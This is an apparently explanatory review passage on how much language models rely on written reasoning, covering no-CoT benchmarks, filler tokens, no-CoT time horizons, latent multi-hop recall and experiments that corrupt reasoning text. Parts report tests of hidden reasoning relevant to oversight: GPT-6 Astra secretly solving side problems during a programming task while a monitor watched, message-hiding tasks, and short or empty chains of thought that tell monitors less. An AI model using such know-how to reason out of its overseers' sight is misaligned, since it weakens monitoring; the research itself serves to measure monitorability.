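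London and Kanade also found that filler tokens helped only with extra labels. To test how much of the benefit on parity came from giving more positions access to the whole input, they removed the causal mask, which has the same effect. Their two-layer models without the mask stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, but the models with filler tokens did even better.

As with the permutations, failure without extra tokens doesn't prove that a model lacks the capacity to solve the problem. Pfau and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that a transformer with ten million parameters could solve 3SUM for up to 10,000 items, though they consider that figure unrealistic for trained models. Dots would probably help larger models only on harder problems, and Pfau and colleagues doubt that adding whole numbers would be hard enough. A language model would also need suitable examples to learn from, and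 most written reasoning is unsuitable because each step builds on the last.

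## Tests of large models with and without written steps

Large language models are harder to study than small ones trained on a single task, because they can also recall an answer or recognise a familiar type of problem. To measure how much a model depends on written steps, researchers test it on the same questions when it may reason in writing and when it must answer immediately, a condition called no-CoT (no chain of thought).

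### Which questions need written steps

Kurtulush made this comparison with three open models released in 2024 and five standard benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH contain school and competition mathematics problems. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions that simple word-matching programs get wrong. HumanEval requires writing short Python functions. The models could write at most 32 tokens without written steps, or 64 on MATH, and 2,048 with them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under each condition.

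| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written steps added 54 to 68 percentage points in mathematics, but only 0 to 5 on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had predicted that reasoning would lower the MMLU and ARC scores by adding noise, but it didn't. On HumanEval, the comparison was instead between writing code directly and explaining it first. The no-CoT limit there was 256 tokens, because a function doesn't fit into 32. The smallest model scored 29 points lower when it explained first, and Kurtulush gives no reason for the drop.

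The need for written steps also varied within the mathematics benchmarks. Kurtulush grouped GSM8K problems by the number of calculator steps they require and MATH problems by a count of equations. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B, again in percent:

| Steps | GSM8K, no-CoT | GSM8K, with CoT | MATH, no-CoT | MATH, with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
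| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

Without CoT, accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, while with CoT it changed little. A limit on serial depth could cause this, but problems with more steps also tend to be longer and involve more numbers, so there are more ways to get them wrong. Depth can't be the only difficulty, because a model with 64 layers has plenty of depth for one calculation, yet it got almost half of the one-step GSM8K problems in the first row wrong. The last GSM8K group contains only 14 problems, so 7.1% is a single correct answer. Kurtulush published a similar breakdown for HumanEval, but it can't be right, because the groups score 29%, 18% and 0% without CoT while the whole benchmark scores 62%.

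Kurtulush links the results to complexity classes, treating GSM8K and MATH as P-complete and MMLU and ARC as in TC0. These labels are only loose analogies, because the classes concern inputs of unlimited length and very few GSM8K problems have more than six steps. Kurtulush also had another model, Gemma-2-27B, label up to 200 questions per benchmark by the type of computation they need. Its labels matched Kurtulush's on 96% of the GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of the ARC questions. The step counts seem cruder than complexity classes, but they are better evidence.

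Popular benchmarks often end up in training data, so the models may also have memorised answers. Kurtulush checked for this on GSM8K by using GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the problems. Written steps still added 60 to 65 points, so the models weren't simply recalling answers. MMLU and ARC had no such check, and some of the models' 69–95% scores without CoT may reflect recall. High scores also leave little room for improvement, so the small gains from CoT don't prove that the questions need only shallow computation.

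A much larger analysis by Sprague and colleagues (2025), which Kurtulush cites, supports the general pattern. It covered more than 100 papers, as well as tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that CoT helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Models trained to explain their reasoning are also unused to answering immediately. Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, avoided this problem in 2021 by training a model with six billion parameters to give only the final answer. It got 5.2% of the problems right, compared with 20.6% for one trained to write out its working. Practice at answering directly therefore didn't remove the need for written steps, at least in a model of that size.

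### Filler tokens and repeated problems

Kurtulush acknowledges that this kind of comparison can't separate the benefit of reading back written results from the benefit of the extra computation. Filler tokens can help separate the two because they add computation without adding written results.

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that adding rows of dots did not help the models they tested. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that models released before 2024 did not benefit either, but that many later ones did, without the special training that Pfau and colleagues' small models needed. One test used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and Hungarian high-school competitions. The prompt gave the model ten solved examples and then a problem, and the model had to answer immediately with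 a number. In some runs the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, and in others it contained the problem five times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Problem only | Counting to 300 | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
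| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |

If filler made no difference, a gain as large as Claude Opus 4.5's would occur by chance about four times in ten million. The earliest model with a measurable benefit was Claude 3 Opus, whose score rose from 19.2% to 21.9% when the problem appeared five times in the prompt. GPT-5.1, though released later, showed no measurable benefit.

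Greenblatt also generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. On these, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%, and ten copies of the problem raised it to 59.8%. Counting to 1,000 helped less, raising accuracy to 55.5%. For Gemini 3 Pro, counting to 100 cut accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, but repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

Perhaps the extra text doesn't help the model compute anything, and the changed prompt merely signals that a correct answer matters. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by changing the announcement and the filler separately:

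| What the prompt contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No announcement and no filler | 45.2% |
| An announcement of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |
| Filler, but no announcement | 50.4% |
| Filler announced as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler announced as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |

The filler itself made the difference. What it consisted of hardly mattered, since repeated dots gave 50% and meaningless Latin text 51%.

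The mask may explain why repeating a problem helps. At the first numbers in a problem, the model can't attend to the question that follows, so it can't yet determine what to calculate. In the second copy, as with filler, every position can attend to the whole problem, and different positions could work on different parts of the calculation. Greenblatt described this as a basic form of metacognition, because the model must somehow select what to compute at each position, but later said the term needed more qualification.

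The experiment doesn't show what kind of computation the model performs at the extra positions. Both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt notes that better arithmetic alone could explain all the gains. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 gained only about an eighth as much from filler as from up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, with which it solved 90.6% of them.

Greenblatt took more care than most to ensure that models answered immediately. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt started the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to continue with the answer. This isn't possible with the other models, so their prompts ended with the word instead, which is a weaker safeguard.

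Without written steps, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% on MATH and on past papers from the AIME and AMC competitions, regardless of how difficult the problems were. This strongly suggests that it had memorised answers, so Greenblatt didn't use those problems. On his own collection, accuracy fell smoothly as problems got harder. Most of these problems have probably appeared in training data, but usually not next to their answers. Kurtulush did use MATH, but the older and smaller models tested scored only 5–32% without written steps, so memorisation could account for less of their performance.

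### Time horizons without written steps

A percentage on one benchmark is a poor measure of a model's general ability to work without CoT, and it stops being informative once models get everything right. A time horizon instead measures this ability by how long people take to do the tasks that a model can handle. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., 2026) measures the no-CoT time horizons of 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Its suite, Think Fast, has 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, software tool use, and safety-related tasks such as hiding messages in text.

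For each question, they estimated how long a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then fitted a logistic curve, which describes how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and h and s are fitted parameters. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent s determines how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. For example, with h = 3 minutes and s = 0.5, a model would succeed on 67% of tasks that take people 45 seconds and on 33% of tasks that take 12 minutes. A model with a three-minute horizon can therefore fail at some shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones.

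GPT-5.5 had a no-CoT horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues calculated these intervals by repeating the analysis 10,000 times with different random selections of benchmarks, questions and runs. The intervals are wide because the results depend heavily on the selection.

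Horizons for software tasks that models do with written reasoning have grown faster. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days, and METR (2026), an evaluation group that tracks these horizons, gives 196 days for a trend that goes back to GPT-2. Over three years, doubling every 373 days multiplies a horizon by about eight, while doubling every 182 days multiplies it by 65. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that the growth rates differ is weaker than the central estimates suggest, because the confidence interval for the no-CoT doubling time includes 182 days and the software tasks differ from most of those in Think Fast.

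Human times are a weak point of the method. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials for others, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when the team used only questions with measured times. They also measured difficulty without human times. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted each question eight times with written reasoning, and the shortest successful attempt set the question's length in tokens. By this measure, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, with a doubling time of 437 days and an interval of 341 to 571 days. This narrower interval leaves out uncertainty in the token counts.

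Neither measure gives the number of dependent steps in a model's computation. People need time to read a question and are slow to multiply large numbers, while a transformer can do much of this work in parallel. Many of the 1,500 tokens that o3-mini writes are phrasing or checking. A model with a longer horizon can do more useful work without writing, but this could come from more knowledge or better parallel methods rather than more steps in sequence.

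Some of the questions test factual recall, which raises the estimated horizon without any reasoning. The estimates could also be too low, because models trained to reason at length may do badly when they have to answer at once, and a better prompt might reveal more ability. Ward and colleagues used special prompts and restrictions on the output format to prevent reasoning before the answer. Some tasks still require long answers or several rounds of action, which could let a model work in stages, but including them made little difference to the trend.

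In the earlier *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt estimated a similar horizon for mathematics alone, 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5, and found that horizons had doubled every nine months. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, based on a typical participant in the AIME. These participants are strong mathematics students, so 3.5 minutes of their time may be harder work than three minutes for the people in Think Fast.

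Greenblatt also expressed the benefit of repeating a problem as a change in time horizon. For models that could use repeats, the horizon grew by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. At one doubling every nine months, this equals three to four months of progress.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do far more without CoT than its predecessors, even when it has to give a number immediately and so can't reason within the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about three doublings, which would have taken more than two years at the rate Greenblatt found for mathematics. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training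 data, which would inflate the figure.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), by the Think Fast team, tests Astra on 37 of the team's benchmarks, including 31 that require only a single-token answer. It estimates that the model's no-CoT time horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The team had expected horizons to reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

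The estimate is rough because the benchmarks have become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on four. When a model gets nearly everything right, it is hard to tell from the data at what task length its success rate falls to one half. For the single-token tasks, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and a very flat curve (s = 0.276). This curve predicts that Astra, without writing anything down, would solve about a third of tasks that take people 32 hours. The confidence interval for the horizon started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper limit.

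To get a more plausible curve, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail every one. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly solved gave 9 minutes, but that is probably too low, because it excludes the tasks on which the model did best.

The answer depends on how many failures the team assumes. With a single imaginary benchmark of two-hour tasks, the median estimate is 1.1 hours, and the interval extends to 219 hours. With 20 benchmarks starting at two hours, the median is 16 minutes. Astra does fail most of the shorter number puzzles in the suite, which is some evidence that it would fail some kinds of long task. But nobody has tested it on the imaginary tasks, and a score of exactly zero on all of them is a strong assumption. The upper limit of one hour is therefore much less certain than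 the finding that Astra's horizon is longer than GPT-5.5's.

The scores on individual benchmarks give a clearer picture of the change. All of these are percentages of correct answers without CoT:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GSM1k, school mathematics problems like those in GSM8K | 84 | 97 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
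| Sally-Anne questions about what characters believe | 59 | 99 |
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract pattern puzzles | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder versions of these puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

The best models no longer need written steps for school mathematics, where those steps made such a difference to Kurtulush's models. Sudoku and KenKen are still difficult without CoT. Solving a Sudoku requires testing possibilities and often revising them, and a single pass leaves little opportunity for that. An overall horizon hides large differences between tasks. When the team fitted a separate curve to each of the 16 benchmarks that still gave usable results, the horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a task of spotting sabotage from an AI system's actions. The middle values were only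 two to three minutes.

With the ten imaginary benchmarks included, Astra's horizon for 80% success is about 1.5 minutes, less than a tenth of its horizon for 50% success.

The gains could have causes other than better serial reasoning. Astra also improved from 64% to 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that depend heavily on knowledge. Some competition problems may have appeared in Astra's training data, and Greenblatt's checks for memorisation covered Claude models, not Astra. But memorisation can't explain Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on newly written chains of factual questions.

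Filler tokens help Astra more than they helped Opus 4.5. On 897 competition problems, apparently almost the same set that Greenblatt used, counting to 500 raised Astra's accuracy from 77.1% to 89.5%. Opus 4.5 needed up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning to reach a similar level. The benefit again depended on the task. Filler raised accuracy by at most 4.5 points on hash calculations, which are serial, and counting to ten lowered accuracy by 14 points on numerical questions about strategic scheming.

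Outside researchers could not switch off Astra's reasoning. OpenAI has a setting that does this but doesn't plan to make it available. Think Fast instead used low reasoning effort and a prompt that told the model to answer from recall. OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens for all 71,000 answers in the filler experiment. The tests therefore depend on that count being accurate, but OpenAI found the same improvement when it disabled reasoning internally.

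### Long calculations without written steps

LatentMathBench, another test from 2026, avoids both memorised answers and estimates of human time. Each problem is a randomly generated program that gives a few variables starting values and then changes one variable per line, for example with "b = b - d". The model has to give one variable's final value without writing any reasoning. A model's score is the number of lines at which it answers correctly half the time.

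In the original version, Astra could handle about four times as many lines as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4. But on long programs with only one variable, Astra could sometimes predict the result from patterns without following every step. For example, dividing a small number by a larger one and rounding down always gives zero, so the steps before the division no longer affect the result.

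Two stricter versions prevent this. One contains only swaps between variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive or, which flips selected binary digits. Unlike division, these operations don't discard information, so patterns in the results are much less useful. All the models scored lower on both versions, but Astra still scored about three times as high as the others. The comparison doesn't include Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

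A model can combine swaps in pairs, as the small transformers in earlier experiments learned to do, so swaps are not a pure test of serial computation. The arithmetic version with one variable is a better test of this, because combining lines in pairs takes a lot of computation when the variable can have many values. Even so, the score measures the length of program the model can handle, not the number of calculations it does in sequence.

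A modest increase in depth could raise these scores substantially. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, although Astra's design may let it use that depth differently. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on permutations, doubling a small model from 12 to 24 layers increased the length it could track almost sixfold. Astra could therefore have achieved its sevenfold lead over GPT-4 with at most twice the depth, if it has learned an efficient method. Better training could also explain much of the lead, because many earlier models failed on tasks for which they had enough layers.

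Astra still needs written steps for harder mathematics. OpenAI selected problems for which the model normally writes between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and asked it to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra work. On easier tasks, the model more often leaves its chain of thought short or empty. Astra's written reasoning is less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and OpenAI found that these short or empty chains of thought account for most of the difference.

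## Evidence from inside models and from altered reasoning text

Test scores with and without written steps show how much a model gains from writing out steps, but not where it does its serial work. To find out, researchers look for intermediate results inside the forward pass while a model answers a question that chains facts together. They also alter the text of a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

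### Two facts in one forward pass

To immediately name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then his spouse as Yoko Ono. Earlier research suggests that models store such facts mostly in the feed-forward blocks of a few neighbouring layers. If an 80-layer model has identified Lennon by layer 20, it can use weights in layer 40 that link him to Ono. If those weights are only in layer 10, it can't use them because that layer has already run. The k-hop constructions avoid this problem because the prompt contains all the information, and any layer can look it up.

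Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, searched for the two steps in six open models with 32 to 80 layers. They read an internal vector by inserting it into another prompt, which got the model to describe what the vector represented. At the last token of "Imagine", this method recovered the intermediate answer for 41% to 78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the intermediate answer first became readable there at about layer 8 on average, and the final answer first became readable at the last token of the prompt at about layer 17. The intermediate answer appeared at an earlier layer than the final answer in all six models.

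They then took questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. They recorded a vector at one layer, ran the prompt again and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position. This lets the model apply facts stored in the lower layers to a result it had computed too late to use them. The method, which they call back-patching, produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions.

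These percentages probably overstate how many failures come from bad timing. A question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and an 80-layer model has 3,160 possible pairs. Also, only four of the six models showed the intermediate answer appearing later in failed questions than in successful ones, and the difference was at most three layers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answered a similar question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They approximated the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, and mapped how the features affected each other. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

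They checked this map by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating California ones, and the model then answered "Sacramento". The intermediate result therefore affected the answer, which reading it from a vector could not have shown. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path, so a correct answer can come partly from reasoning and partly from association. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows that a model can reason in two steps internally, but not how often it does.

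### When separately learned facts fail to combine

Shortcuts make it hard to test this ability with real facts. If the training text often mentioned "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, a model might produce the answer without first identifying Lennon. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

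In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also contained a question that combined both facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243 pairs, it contained only the separate facts. The models learned these facts and could usually combine them in writing, but without written steps they did no better than chance.

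If the facts had ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would have been in a usable order, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first fact of each pair into the layers up to layer 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the order of the facts across layers can't be the only obstacle.

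The researchers suspect that the model represents "Hay" differently as an output and as an input. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns whom Russ married, but it receives "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal vector that leads to the output "Hay" may therefore not trigger the lookup of Hay's birthplace. If so, writing out the steps not only gives the model another pass through its layers but also turns an output into an ordinary input token.

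The result also depended on how the model had encountered the facts:

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one from the original training | About 20% |

In the last case, the model might learn an invented person's favourite programming language and then have to say who created that language. It correctly answered only about 65% of direct questions about the real facts, so it combined roughly a third of the pairs it could have. The shortcuts that Yang and colleagues worried about can't explain this success, because the person was invented for the experiment. Balesni and colleagues have no explanation for why one real fact makes such a difference.

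### How many lookups recent models manage

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested newer models on real facts linked by numbers. A question might ask which US state was the Nth to join the union, where N is the age at which someone died. A third hop might ask for that state's flower. Training text is unlikely to connect the first fact with the last, and guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

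GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Two later models did better, especially when the prompt counted to 300 after the question:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

At four hops, every model was at or near chance. If each extra hop only added the same risk of error, Gemini's score, which had fallen from 60% to 34%, would have been about 19% at four hops. The steeper drop is consistent with a shortage of usable layers, although the four-hop questions also use a different mix of facts. Gemini's scores are less certain than Claude's because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may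 have gone unreported.

Finding the facts in the weights seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included a table for every hop and repeated the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

GPT-6 Astra manages longer chains from memory. In a series of newly written questions from September 2026, each question refers to a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each successive question identifies the city less directly, which adds a step.

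| How the question identifies the city | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the difference between 70% and 62% means little. The number of steps is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Astra always answered a question that involved the grain used to make sake, even when the prompt identified sake only as the national drink of the country with a red disc on its flag. Greenblatt notes that a familiar description can work almost like a name, as "17th US president" does for Andrew Johnson, so it hardly requires a separate lookup.

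Astra's accuracy seems to break down at around four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. A person who knew the facts would probably need less than two minutes for any of these questions, far less than most estimates of Astra's no-CoT time horizon, so chains of lookups seem to be a relative weakness. If Astra does run its layers more than once, as reported, its intermediate results pass again through the lower layers, where the facts are stored, much as in back-patching. That could explain the improvement over Sol without a large increase in total depth, but nobody has tested this on Astra.

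### Cutting and corrupting written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can test how much the answer depends on the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of reasoning short and made a 175-billion-parameter model answer from what was left. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Inserting a mistake into the chain and letting the model continue gave a similar ranking of tasks.

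A model's answer can depend heavily on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil-service examination, written steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on those steps more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a correct chain of reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024. The last column shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

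| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the errors on GSM8K were changed numbers or operations, while those on the other benchmarks were false statements. When Jia and Mu also changed numbers in the harder arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, the model followed the error 64.5% of the time. Models therefore seem to depend more on written steps when the task is hard for them. But they are also worse at noticing mistakes in hard problems, and this experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

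Models trained to reason at length recover much more often. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of thought of nine open reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used seven kinds of changes, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times. In most settings, most of the continuations were right for nearly every problem. However, the study used only problems that all nine models had solved, including one with 1.5 billion parameters, so the problems were easy for the larger models. Recovery might be much rarer on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

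The most consistently harmful change was rewording the chain without changing its meaning. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Rewording removed many of these phrases, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Rewording had made little difference in Lanham and colleagues' earlier experiment, perhaps because those chains averaged only four sentences and contained less self-checking to remove.

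Von Recum and colleagues also had one model finish another's altered chain. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, reached the right answer on 97% of problems when it continued the smallest model's chains, while the smallest model reached it on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's. Recovery therefore depended mainly on which model continued the chain, rather than on the quality of the earlier text.

### Recovered or never used

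If a model gives the same answer after an edit, it may never have used the altered step, or it may have used the step and then corrected the error. Jia and Mu had another language model sort the successful continuations into these two groups. It classified between 4% and 89% of them as ignoring the error, depending on how they worded the instructions. The measurement of how often the tested model followed the error is much more reliable, because two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they checked.

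Chain length is better evidence of repair. After von Recum and colleagues inserted a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more than in their original chains, and the ninth wrote almost five times as much. The models were redoing or checking work in writing, so they may have needed the written steps even when their answers didn't change.

A chain can also contain the same information more than once. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often still reach the right answer after an edit to one important step, because they could recover the information from other steps.

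Replacing the whole chain avoids this problem but tests only whether the model needs the chain to reach its answer. One measure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the chain with three dots and labels the original chain unfaithful if the answer stays the same. But the model may still have used the original chain, even if it can reach the same answer without it.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, allow for redundancy by testing each step twice. They change the numbers in the step and make the model answer immediately, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average of its two effects on the probability of the original answer:

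score = ½ × (effect with earlier steps intact + effect with earlier steps changed)

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score averages the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21, whereas the first test alone would give 0.02 and make the step look almost useless.

On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. But the score measures only what the model would answer directly after a step. After an early calculation, the model may be unable to give the final answer whether the calculation is right or wrong, so the step scores close to zero even if later steps build on it. In line with this explanation, they found that later steps scored higher on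 average and that most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains barely reduced accuracy. This is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the remaining steps may already contain results from the deleted ones. A training experiment by Zhao and colleagues is more convincing. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the shortened chains, and its average output on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens while accuracy stayed at 88%. At least a third of its usual text was therefore unnecessary.

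### Text written after the answer is settled

Some reasoning text is unnecessary because the model already has its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for when this happens in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its internal vectors. At various points in each chain of thought, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when stopped there, and with the judgement of another language model that read only the text.

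On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. This contrast between the benchmarks was clear for DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss still showed a noticeable mismatch between the internal signs of an answer and the text on the GPQA questions.

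A probe can show that information about the answer is present, but not that the model's answer won't change. Boppana and colleagues therefore tested stopping the chain once the probe predicted the answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. So even on hard questions, some of the text came after the answer was settled, but much of the earlier text helped the model reach it.

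How much of the text a model needs also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could decode the answer much earlier in the reasoning text of the full DeepSeek-R1 than in that of a version with 1.5 billion parameters, so a small model may need passages that add nothing for a large one.

The importance of written reasoning steps also depends on the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step's importance by sampling many continuations from the points before and after it. Chains usually contained at least one step that made a lasting change of 0.1 or more in the expected result. When the prompt hinted at an answer, most chains contained no such step, although the model still wrote out its reasoning.

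Some decisions come before any reasoning text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before a model had written any tokens, its internal vectors could sometimes be used to predict whether it would call an external tool. When the researchers shifted the vectors towards the opposite decision, the model changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and its text often justified the new choice. Choosing whether to call a tool may take very few serial steps, so this doesn't conflict with the evidence that models need written steps for long calculations.

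### Needing to write and tending to write

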